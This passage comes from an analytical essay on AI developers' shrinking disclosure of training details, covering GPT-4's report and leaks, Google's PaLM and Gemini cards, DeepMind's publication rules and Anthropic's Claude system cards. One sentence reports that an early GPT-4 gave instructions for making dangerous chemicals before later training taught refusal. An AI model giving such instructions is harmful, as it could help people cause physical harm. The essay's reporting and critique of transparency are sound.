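| Named data sources | Two sets of mathematics problems, and parts of a test collection that got in by mistake |
| Data mixture | Mostly English, mostly from before September 2021; no shares |
| Filtering | Removal of erotic text with classifiers and a word list |
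| Optimiser settings | Nothing |
| Training compute | Only the compute of smaller runs as a fraction of GPT-4's |
| Hardware and duration | Microsoft's Azure cloud; training finished in August 2022 |
| Post-training method and data | Several methods in some detail; no amounts of data |

The dates put a rough limit on the length of the run. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a "test run" of a rebuilt training system, and that it fixed some bugs before training GPT-4. The main run therefore probably fell between early 2022 and August of that year. Calculating the compute used would also require the number and type of chips.

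OpenAI disclosed the most about post-training. As with ChatGPT, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. According to the system card, OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would like, then trained GPT-4 to score well with it. To control refusals more precisely, OpenAI had another copy of GPT-4 grade each answer against a written rubric, whose categories included a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal and a harmful answer. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

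The system card also explains how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to invent fewer facts when it works from a text the user supplies. GPT-4 answered a request, listed the false claims in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times if necessary. OpenAI then used the original and corrected answers as a training example for the reward model. Another developer could try this from the description alone, although OpenAI didn't publish how many examples it used.

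These methods contributed little to GPT-4's exam results. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the model averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining. It had described the training that made GPT-4 more polite and careful, but withheld nearly everything about pretraining. Both of its reasons could explain this choice, because rivals and anyone hoping to build a dangerous model would want the pretraining details most.

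OpenAI also published checks for contamination. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the pretraining data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the data. It then rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39 per cent of the questions matched, but GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 when OpenAI left them out. On the multiple-choice part of an English literature exam, 82 per cent matched, and the score fell from 73 to 60 per cent. Only ten questions were left, so the drop is weak evidence that contamination had raised the score. In the essay part, every question matched.

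This method misses reworded questions. It can also count a question as contaminated when the training data contained only the reading passage, not the answer. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of error and said it hadn't checked the post-training data. Outsiders didn't have the data to run a better check, so they had to trust the percentages, as they had with GPT-3.

OpenAI deliberately mixed some practice problems into GPT-4's pretraining data. They came from GSM-8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems that are each divided into a training part and a test part. OpenAI used only problems from the training parts, and they made up a tiny fraction of the pretraining data. GPT-4 then scored 92.0 per cent on the GSM-8K test, compared with 57.1 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat this result as falling between that of a model meeting a new kind of task and that of one tuned for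 the test. Most of the other models in the comparison had seen no such practice problems. During its checks OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the results. These three collections of test questions are the only datasets that OpenAI named in its account of pretraining.

The report also credits staff by team and role, from "training run babysitting" to legal work. Some of them had written papers at DeepMind. Trevor Cai, who led the work on throughput (the speed at which the computers process training data), co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and Jack Rae, who ran the research benchmarks, was first author of the Gopher paper. Although OpenAI withheld its methods, knowledge of how to train these models still moved between companies when people changed jobs.

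### A compute axis without an amount

OpenAI gave a whole section of the report to what it calls predictable scaling. A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how good the model would be. It trained a series of small models by the same method and measured the loss of each on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a curve:

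L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the compute and L is the loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used, and b is a negative number that determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched GPT-4's final loss.

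OpenAI's second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a computer can mark. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in each group. The report has a chart for only one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

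OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't predict everything. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders couldn't repeat the predictions, because OpenAI published neither the code it tested on nor the settings of the small models. Still, other laboratories learned from the result that small training runs could predict the loss of a model trained with ten thousand times as much compute.

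The horizontal axis of both charts shows compute, with GPT-4's own compute set to 1. A model trained with a thousandth as much appears at 0.001. To see why this hides the amount, let G be GPT-4's compute and x the fraction of it that another model used, so that C = xG. The curve becomes

L = a(xG)^b + c = (aG^b)x^b + c

The exponent b and the constant c are unchanged, so readers can still see the shape of the curve and the accuracy of the forecast in the chart. But G now appears only in the bracket, combined with a, and OpenAI published neither. Readers can measure the bracket's value from the chart, but infinitely many pairs of a and G would produce that value. If GPT-4 had used ten times as much compute, a different value of a would give the same chart.

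### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to train AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 64 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the estimate. If it is right, the small models used to forecast GPT-4's loss each took at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, slightly less than the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 paper.

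Even an exact compute figure would not determine the model's size. By the 6ND rule, 2 × 10^25 FLOP means that parameters times training tokens is about 3.3 × 10^24. The table shows very different models that fit this product. The last column is based on two operations per parameter for each token the model writes.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP per token written |
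|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 12 trillion | 43 | 0.56 trillion |
| 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 20 | 0.82 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 3.3 | 2 trillion |

The middle row follows Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The model in the first row would have been trained on 3.6 times as much text as the model in the last row, and would need less than a third of the computing to generate each token. A competitor setting its prices would want to know which row is closest to GPT-4, as would a publisher trying to estimate how much text OpenAI had collected.

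Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, gave one official hint when he told Kahn that GPT-4's greater accuracy seemed to come partly from its larger size and training dataset. OpenAI hadn't published the size of GPT-3.5 either, so readers couldn't work out GPT-4's size from this comparison.

Other figures have leaked, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of them. Soon after the launch, the news website Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters, citing eight people familiar with the matter. A more detailed leak gave 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeats. If every token passed through all 1.8 trillion parameters, training would have taken about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times Epoch's estimate. The leak and the estimate agree only if each token used about 260 billion parameters, a seventh of the total. That is possible in a mixture-of-experts model,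 which sends each token through a few of its many blocks. But the agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because people who estimate GPT-4's compute could have used the leaks.

### Competition first, safety later

An hour after the GPT-4 announcement, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, declined to discuss how the model differed from its predecessor. He added, "It's pretty competitive out there", according to *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023), an article in MIT Technology Review. He told Kahn that OpenAI was secretive mainly because it didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly, and that safety would become an important reason as models became more capable.

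Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was most explicit in his interview with The Verge, which Vincent published as *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The GPT-4 report mentions both reasons in one clause as though they were equal, but by Sutskever's account OpenAI withheld the details mainly to stay ahead of competitors.

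OpenAI faced real competition when it released GPT-4. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, five weeks earlier. OpenAI had taken billions of dollars in investment, mostly from Microsoft, which by then also held exclusive business licences, as Vincent noted. Microsoft supplied the computers for training as well, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, and was already using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine to challenge Google. When OpenAI published the GPT-3 tables in 2020, no company was earning much from a chatbot. After ChatGPT, OpenAI could lose customers if the details it published saved a rival a few months of work. The Chinchilla paper had already shown how much compute a rival could save by using published research.

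It is harder to judge whether the secrecy worked. By spring 2024, both Google and Anthropic were reporting scores above GPT-4's on some of the same tests. They might have reached those scores sooner with OpenAI's training details, or they might already have known most of them.

Sutskever's safety argument was mainly about the future. He told Vincent that at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models, so it made sense not to disclose them. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI is unwise.

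This argument supports withholding the parameters far better than withholding facts about training, a distinction OpenAI itself had drawn with GPT-2. Anyone with a copy of LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked a few weeks before GPT-4's release, could run it without Meta's controls. To misuse facts about training, someone would first have to train a similar model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

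The GPT-4 System Card gives a stronger safety argument under the heading "Acceleration". OpenAI worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards and leave less time to prepare for more powerful systems. Publishing the training details could speed up that race, even if only a handful of companies and governments could afford to use them. But details that speed up the race do so by helping OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI also has a competitive reason to withhold them. Outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone whether the motive was safety or competition.

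OpenAI's other decisions offer some evidence. It hired forecasters with good track records to predict what would reduce acceleration, and their suggestions included delaying GPT-4 by another six months and launching it more quietly. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before the release, partly to reduce acceleration. It withheld the training details, which protected its sales, but didn't delay the release any further, which would have reduced them.

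In early 2025 a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model parameters and publishing research. Altman said they were discussing it and that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone at the company shared his view, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked his change of position to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which would make it another response to competition.

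### The critics, and which facts matter for safety

Vincent found that most of the first reactions to the secrecy were negative. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, argued that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. For example, he said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had been trained without snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted that a company has every right to keep its methods private, but called the secrecy a "bad precedent". He asked how outside researchers could suggest a fix if the model went wrong.

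Sutskever conceded that the argument for letting more people study the models to help develop safeguards had merit, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for this purpose. Access answers only part of the criticism, because a researcher might find that GPT-4 gives bad medical advice in Swahili, for example, but couldn't see whether the training data had too little Swahili or too many unreliable medical pages. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for sharing less, but also saw valid concerns about the concentration of power. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role, so that companies wouldn't make such decisions alone.

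The details about data matter more for safety than the others OpenAI withheld. Knowing the sources and the mixture would help researchers predict where the model is unreliable or biased. Knowing how OpenAI filtered the data matters because an early version of GPT-4 gave instructions for making dangerous chemicals. OpenAI trained later versions to refuse, but it also warned in the system card that fine-tuning leaves the pretrained model's underlying abilities in place. OpenAI said that it filtered out erotic text but didn't say whether it tried to remove texts about weapons, though it could have disclosed this without naming any sources.

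Compute also matters for safety, because it shows how fast developers are scaling up and so helps outsiders judge when to expect more dangerous abilities. If OpenAI had published a rounded figure, rivals would have learned roughly how much compute to use, but little about how to use it. The number of layers, the optimiser settings and the number of chips mostly interest competitors. Safety researchers would rarely need them, and the only safety reason for hiding them is the fear of a race between developers. The parameter count is also mainly of commercial interest, because it determines what the model costs to run.

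### The copyright suits

Vincent also asked Sutskever whether OpenAI withheld its training data because of the legal risk, a reason the company hadn't given. Text from the web includes a great deal of copyrighted work, and a list of sources could help copyright owners sue. When GPT-4 came out, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason that it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

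Book authors began suing OpenAI three months later, in June 2023, when the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad filed a case in San Francisco. Their lawyers used the size of Books2, listed in the GPT-3 paper's data table, to estimate that it held nearly 300,000 titles. They argued that only pirate libraries such as Library Genesis offered so many books online. They had no such table for GPT-4. The details OpenAI published in 2020 had given its opponents evidence, so by 2023 it had a legal motive to publish less. That doesn't prove OpenAI acted on the motive, but Sutskever's answer doesn't rule it out.

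The Authors Guild and several well-known writers later sued OpenAI. In court papers unsealed in 2024, the company's lawyers wrote that it had stopped training on the two book collections, Books1 and Books2, in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. OpenAI also stated that it hadn't used them to develop the models then running ChatGPT, which included GPT-4. It didn't say whether GPT-4 was trained on any other books.

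The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, attaching a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called such copying a rare bug and objected that the newspaper had used misleading prompts, some containing long excerpts from the articles. But a model can hardly continue an article word for word over several paragraphs unless it was trained on that text. The examples are therefore good evidence that Times articles were in GPT-4's training data, although they don't show how many or where OpenAI got them. OpenAI itself told a committee of the House of Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

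In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for some of the authors suing it inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. The inspection was confidential, so the public will learn what the lawyers saw only if it appears in a public filing or a judgment.

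## Google from PaLM to Gemini

Eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, Google presented PaLM 2 and kept its size secret too. Thirteen months earlier, Google had published the size, training data and hardware of the first PaLM. Both reports came from Google, so differences between companies' habits can't explain the change.

### PaLM

Google announced PaLM (Pathways Language Model) on 4 April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 of Google's own TPU v4 chips. The chips ran at 57.8 per cent of their theoretical speed, a record for a language model of that scale. Google explained that it achieved this partly by computing two parts of each layer at the same time instead of one after the other, a method any rival with a large cluster could try.

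The PaLM paper gives a full table of layers and widths (the largest model has 118 layers and a width of 18,432), the optimiser settings and a table of the data mixture. Half of the training text came from social media conversations, 27 per cent from filtered web pages, 13 per cent from books, 5 per cent from computer code on GitHub, 4 per cent from Wikipedia and 1 per cent from news. Google trained the model on 780 billion tokens. It didn't name the social media sites or the books, so PaLM's data table has the same weakness as those for GPT-3 and Gopher.

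By the 6ND rule, PaLM took 6 × 5.4 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^11 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. Readers could also see from the published figures that Google would have done better with a smaller model and more text, because PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published a week earlier, had recommended about 20. Google made PaLM 2 smaller and trained it on more text, but did not publish the figures.

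### Bard, a new rule on papers, and a merger

OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two PaLM reports. Google responded on 6 February 2023 by announcing Bard, which it planned to offer first to a small group of "trusted testers", as Fortune (2023) reported.

That same month Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, told his staff that they could publish a paper only after Google had turned the work into a product. The Washington Post reported this in May, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes its account. Dean had run his department like a university, and his researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. According to the Post, Dean told his staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

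In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) saw the merger as a sign that DeepMind would work more closely with the rest of the company. DeepMind had mostly worked on ideas with no immediate use in Google's products, but the merged laboratory would build the models used in those products.

### PaLM 2

Google presented PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023. Like OpenAI, it stated in its technical report that it was withholding further details of its model's size and architecture, but it gave no reason there.

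For PaLM 2, Google gave comparisons instead of numbers. It wrote that the largest PaLM 2 model was "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM but took more compute to train (quoted in Willison, 2023). Since D = C/6N, where D is training tokens, C is compute and N is model size, PaLM 2 must have been trained on more than PaLM's 780 billion tokens. Google confirmed that the new dataset was much larger. But the comparisons set no upper limit on the tokens or compute, and no lower limit on the model's size.

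Google was more open about general principles. Its researchers had repeated the Chinchilla experiment on their own models and concluded that the amount of data matters at least as much as model size, according to Synced (2023). On its PaLM 2 web page, Google recommended increasing the two in proportion. It also described a more varied data mixture than PaLM's, with hundreds of human and programming languages, mathematical equations and scientific papers. The scaling finding was useful confirmation for other laboratories, but they could already read the main result in DeepMind's paper.

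Within a week, CNBC (2023) reported from leaked internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as PaLM. These figures imply about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, three times PaLM's, and about 11 tokens per parameter. They fit all of Google's comparisons, which makes them more believable than the leaks about GPT-4. CNBC also reported that Google and OpenAI both attributed their secrecy to competition.

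The parameter count was commercially sensitive because Google used the model's smaller size as a selling point. On the same web page, it listed faster answers, "fewer parameters to serve" and lower running costs among the smaller model's advantages.

### Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

In December 2023 Google replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini 1.0, which came in three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives parameter counts only for Nano's two versions, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion. Google designed Nano to run on phones and stored each parameter in four bits, so the larger version takes up about 1.6 gigabytes. App developers need to know the file size, and Google could hardly have hidden it from people who had the file on their phones. Ultra and Pro run on Google's own computers, and Google published no parameter count for either. Unlike with PaLM 2, Google didn't state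 that it was withholding information.

The report describes how Google chose several numbers but does not give the numbers themselves. Google used the Chinchilla method to set the number of training tokens for its largest models, and trained the smaller ones for longer than that method recommends. It chose the data mixture by testing candidates on small models, then raised the share of specialised data towards the end of training. It filtered the text with rules and classifiers, and removed test questions.

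Google did not publish Ultra's parameter count (N), training tokens (D) or training compute (C), but the reference to Chinchilla would let readers estimate the other two from any one of them. If Ultra was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then imply about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Both figures are uncertain, because Epoch relied on indirect evidence and Google may have found a different ratio for its own data.

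The Gemini report gave more detail about hardware. It named the chips, TPUv4 and TPUv5e, and said that Ultra's ran in groups of 4,096 spread over several data centres. Google kept spare copies of the model in memory so that training could recover quickly when a chip failed, which raised the share of time spent on useful new work from 85 to 97 per cent. The report didn't state how many groups Google used or for how long. For Pro, it said only that pretraining took "a matter of weeks".

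One experiment in the report shows why outsiders would want to know more about the training data. Google gave its models a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the practice questions for HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description. Ultra's score rose to 96.0 per cent and Pro's to 89.6, while Google had measured GPT-4 at 92.3. Google concluded that scores on such tests are "susceptible to the pretraining dataset composition". But the report had no table of training data to help readers apply this warning to Gemini's other scores.

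In February 2024, Google (2024) disclosed that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts. According to Gradient Flow's *Gemini 1.5 Technical Report*, Google trained it on several groups of 4,096 TPUv4 chips. Knowing that the model is a mixture of experts makes its size harder to guess, if anything, because its speed and price depend mostly on the parameters it uses for each token, and the total may be many times larger. Google later put the size of one small version in its name, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

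### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it made the model free to all Gemini app users. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after the release, and the eight-page card had only a brief section on safety tests. In a Fortune headline, an AI governance expert called this first version "meager" and "worrisome". A 17-page document with details of particular tests followed on 28 April.

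Before the card appeared, Fortune (2025) argued that Google was breaking its promises. In July 2023, Google and other leading developers had signed voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to publish a report with every major public release of a model more powerful than the best then available. The report was to cover the company's safety tests (including tests for dangerous capabilities), the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

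Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. They also promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks and to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in assessing those risks. Under the commitments, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

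In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories also objected that Google mentioned outside testers without naming them, so nobody could tell whether the British government's AI Security Institute was one of them.

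In April Google had said the card was missing because the release was experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In response to the letter, Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. It added that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

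The lawmakers' case is stronger on the purpose of the Seoul text than on its wording, which sets no deadline for the public report. Google could therefore say that it had reported, only late. But people use safety information to decide whether and how to use a model, and millions had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without that information. The label "experimental" described Google's plans for the model and did not change the risk to someone using it in March.

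Neither set of commitments required Google to disclose a parameter count, a token count, a data mixture or a compute figure. Google could have published a long safety report on the day of the release and satisfied its critics while still leaving out all ten training facts. The commitments probably encouraged developers to focus on reporting tests and risks, because developers had promised those reports and journalists checked for them.

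### From the Gemini 2.5 report to Gemini 4 Argon

Google did publish a technical report that summer, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It devotes more pages to how Google built the models than the Gemini 1.0 report does, but most of the extra space goes to improvements in coding, video and other abilities. The description of the data shrank from about 250 words to 110. Google listed public web documents, code, images, audio and video, with a cutoff date of January 2025, and mentioned "new methods" of filtering and removing duplicates without describing them. It didn't mention books, which it had listed for Gemini 1.0, though that doesn't show that it had stopped using them.

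The hardware section is the most detailed part. Google trained the models on TPUv5p chips in several groups of 8,960, so it used at least 17,920. Chips failed several times an hour, and the system kept training on the rest at about 97 per cent of full speed. About one step in 400 looked suspicious enough for Google to repeat it, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. These details are useful to the few companies that run such clusters, but readers can't calculate the total compute from them because Google left out how long training lasted. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 17,920 of these chips perform about 2.8 × 10^23 operations a day, nearly as many as GPT-3's entire training, so a guess that is wrong by a month changes the total by about 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

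Google reported that in post-training it had increased the compute for reinforcement learning and based part of the model's reward on answers that a program can check, but it didn't give the amounts of compute or name the problem sets. It trained its smaller models to imitate a larger model's predictions. To save storage, it kept only the k most likely next tokens for each position, but it didn't give the value of k.

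For the next generation, Google left out even the type of TPU it used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has eight pages, and the training details fill less than two of them. In the hardware paragraph, Google wrote that it used TPUs and that they are good at "the massive computations involved in training LLMs". The sentences about sustainability and software also appear in Google's earlier card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. The table compares the Gemini 3 Pro card with three earlier accounts.

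| Fact | PaLM (2022) | Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 540 billion | Nano only | None | None |
| Architecture | Full dimensions | Transformer; no dimensions | Mixture of experts; no dimensions | Mixture of experts; no dimensions |
| Token count | 780 billion | None; general method only | None | None |
| Named data sources | Wikipedia, GitHub | None | None | None |
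| Data mixture | Six shares | None | None | None |
| Filtering | Described | General steps | "New methods" | General steps |
| Optimiser settings | Yes | None | None | None |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Hardware and duration | 6,144 TPU v4 chips; hours of use | TPUv4 and TPUv5e; no total | TPUv5p in groups of 8,960; no total | "TPUs" |
| Post-training | Mostly not applicable | Methods; few amounts | General methods | Kinds of data |

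The Gemini 3 card improved on earlier cards in one respect, by listing more of the sources of the training data. Google wrote in the card that it was giving more information than before. The sources were public datasets, Google's own crawlers, commercial licences, its business operations and staff, AI-generated text, and the users of its products, subject to its terms of service and their privacy settings. The Gemini 2.5 report had mentioned none of the last five. Users now know that their data may be in the training set, but not which products it came from or how much was used. Google also stated that it respects robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to skip. Publishers can use this file to keep Google from crawling their articles, but they still can't find out whether Google collected any before they changed it.

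Google published far more pages about its next flagship. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, only selected cybersecurity partners could use it at first because it could help hackers. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates the model's card 13 October. On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), both Google staff, set out the company's approach to the model's risks in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

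The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's card has 14 pages and the accompanying safety report 217. He summed up the card's account of training in two short sentences, saying that Google used the usual variety of data sources and typical methods, on TPUs with its usual software. The "Model Training" section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up about one page, in a chapter on safety measures. The rest of the report covers topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

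The safety report's length helps people who want to know what the model might do, but thezvi found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. He also complained that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Tighter review at DeepMind

Press reports from 2025 add to the evidence of Dean's rule. In April, seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company had made its vetting of papers tougher. Three of the former researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made Gemini look bad, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*.

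Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reported that "strategic" papers from Google DeepMind had to wait six months before publication, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that some papers never appeared. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work in which Google's own models did poorly. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

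The sources were anonymous, and a researcher whose paper the company blocked may resent it. The rules they described applied to research papers, and nobody has published the rules for technical reports and model cards. Still, these accounts agree with what Dean reportedly told his staff in 2023 and with the reason CNBC reported for PaLM 2. Safety could explain delaying a paper on flaws in a rival's model, since the rival might need time to fix them, but not holding back a result only because it made Gemini look bad.

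Google's openness about Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download, also suggests that competition is a reason it withholds Gemini's training details. Two weeks before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that it had trained the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens. That is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much compute as PaLM used. Nobody could have worked out the number of tokens from the downloaded file, so Google chose to disclose it. By letting people download the model, Google also gave up the control over its use that it keeps with Gemini. Gemini is more capable, so publishing its training details might carry more risk. But Google also earns money from Gemini, while it gives Gemma away.

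## Claude's system cards grew while the training section stayed short

OpenAI and Google each published the size and training data of a large model before they stopped disclosing such details. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a parameter count, a token count or a compute figure for any Claude model it has sold. Its reports changed mainly in length, growing from fewer than 20 pages in 2023 to 319 in June 2026, while the account of training remained a few short paragraphs.

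### Sizes for research models only

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who is listed first on the scaling paper that DeepMind later corrected. At first they kept publishing the same kinds of figures.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest has 64 layers and a width of 8,192, which gives 51.5 billion parameters by the formula 12 × layers × width². Anthropic pretrained the models on 400 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule the largest took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 40 per cent of GPT-3's compute. According to the paper, the natural-language data was 55 per cent filtered Common Crawl and 32 per cent "internet books", with smaller amounts from sources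 such as Wikipedia and film scripts.

In 2022 Anthropic used models with up to 52 billion parameters in its papers on RLHF and on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It also released some of the human preference data. But when it began selling Claude in March 2023, it didn't say whether Claude was the 52-billion-parameter model, a related model or a new one.

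Since then, readers have mostly been told only how models rank by size. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes in March 2024, *Anthropic Ups the Ante* could report that Opus was the largest and Haiku the smallest, but not how large either was. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A month later, in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi suspected that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 at the most dangerous tasks partly because it was smaller, but he couldn't check because Anthropic had published neither model's size.

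Anthropic came closest to giving a compute figure in statements outside its system cards. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay about DeepSeek that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but declined to give an exact number. He used the figure to argue that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the industry trend. The next month Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a similar amount and didn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

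This upper limit hardly narrows down the model's size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 120N² FLOP, so a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP could have as many as 910 billion parameters. With fewer tokens per parameter, it could have more.

### From Claude 2 to Opus 5.5

In 2023 Anthropic promised a model card with every future release. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* includes training data among the subjects of such a card and adds that these disclosures "allow oversight into a model's development". The table compares what Anthropic has since disclosed about training data. The entry for Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic's (2026) summary on its Transparency Hub, a website with short accounts of each model.

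| Model | Sources of training data | Cut-off date | Data from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | Public web, licensed datasets, users, crowd workers | Early 2023 | What users chose to share |
| Claude 3 (March 2024) | Public web, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors, data generated at Anthropic | August 2023 | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | As for Claude 3, plus users | March 2025 | From users who opted in |
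| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Public web, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models | Not given | Not mentioned |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | As for Fable 5 | June 2026 | Not mentioned |
| Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | As for Fable 5, plus users | Not in the summary | "User data" |

The Claude 2 card also stated that roughly 10 per cent of the training data was not in English. The training sections for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 contain no percentages. For Claude 2.1, Anthropic published only an appendix, where it explained that the model was "not a new base model", so readers knew that most of the older card still applied. To find out whether Opus 5 builds on an earlier model, readers have to look in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires. The entry for "model dependencies" is "Not applicable", which suggests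 that Anthropic didn't build Opus 5 by modifying an earlier model on the European market.

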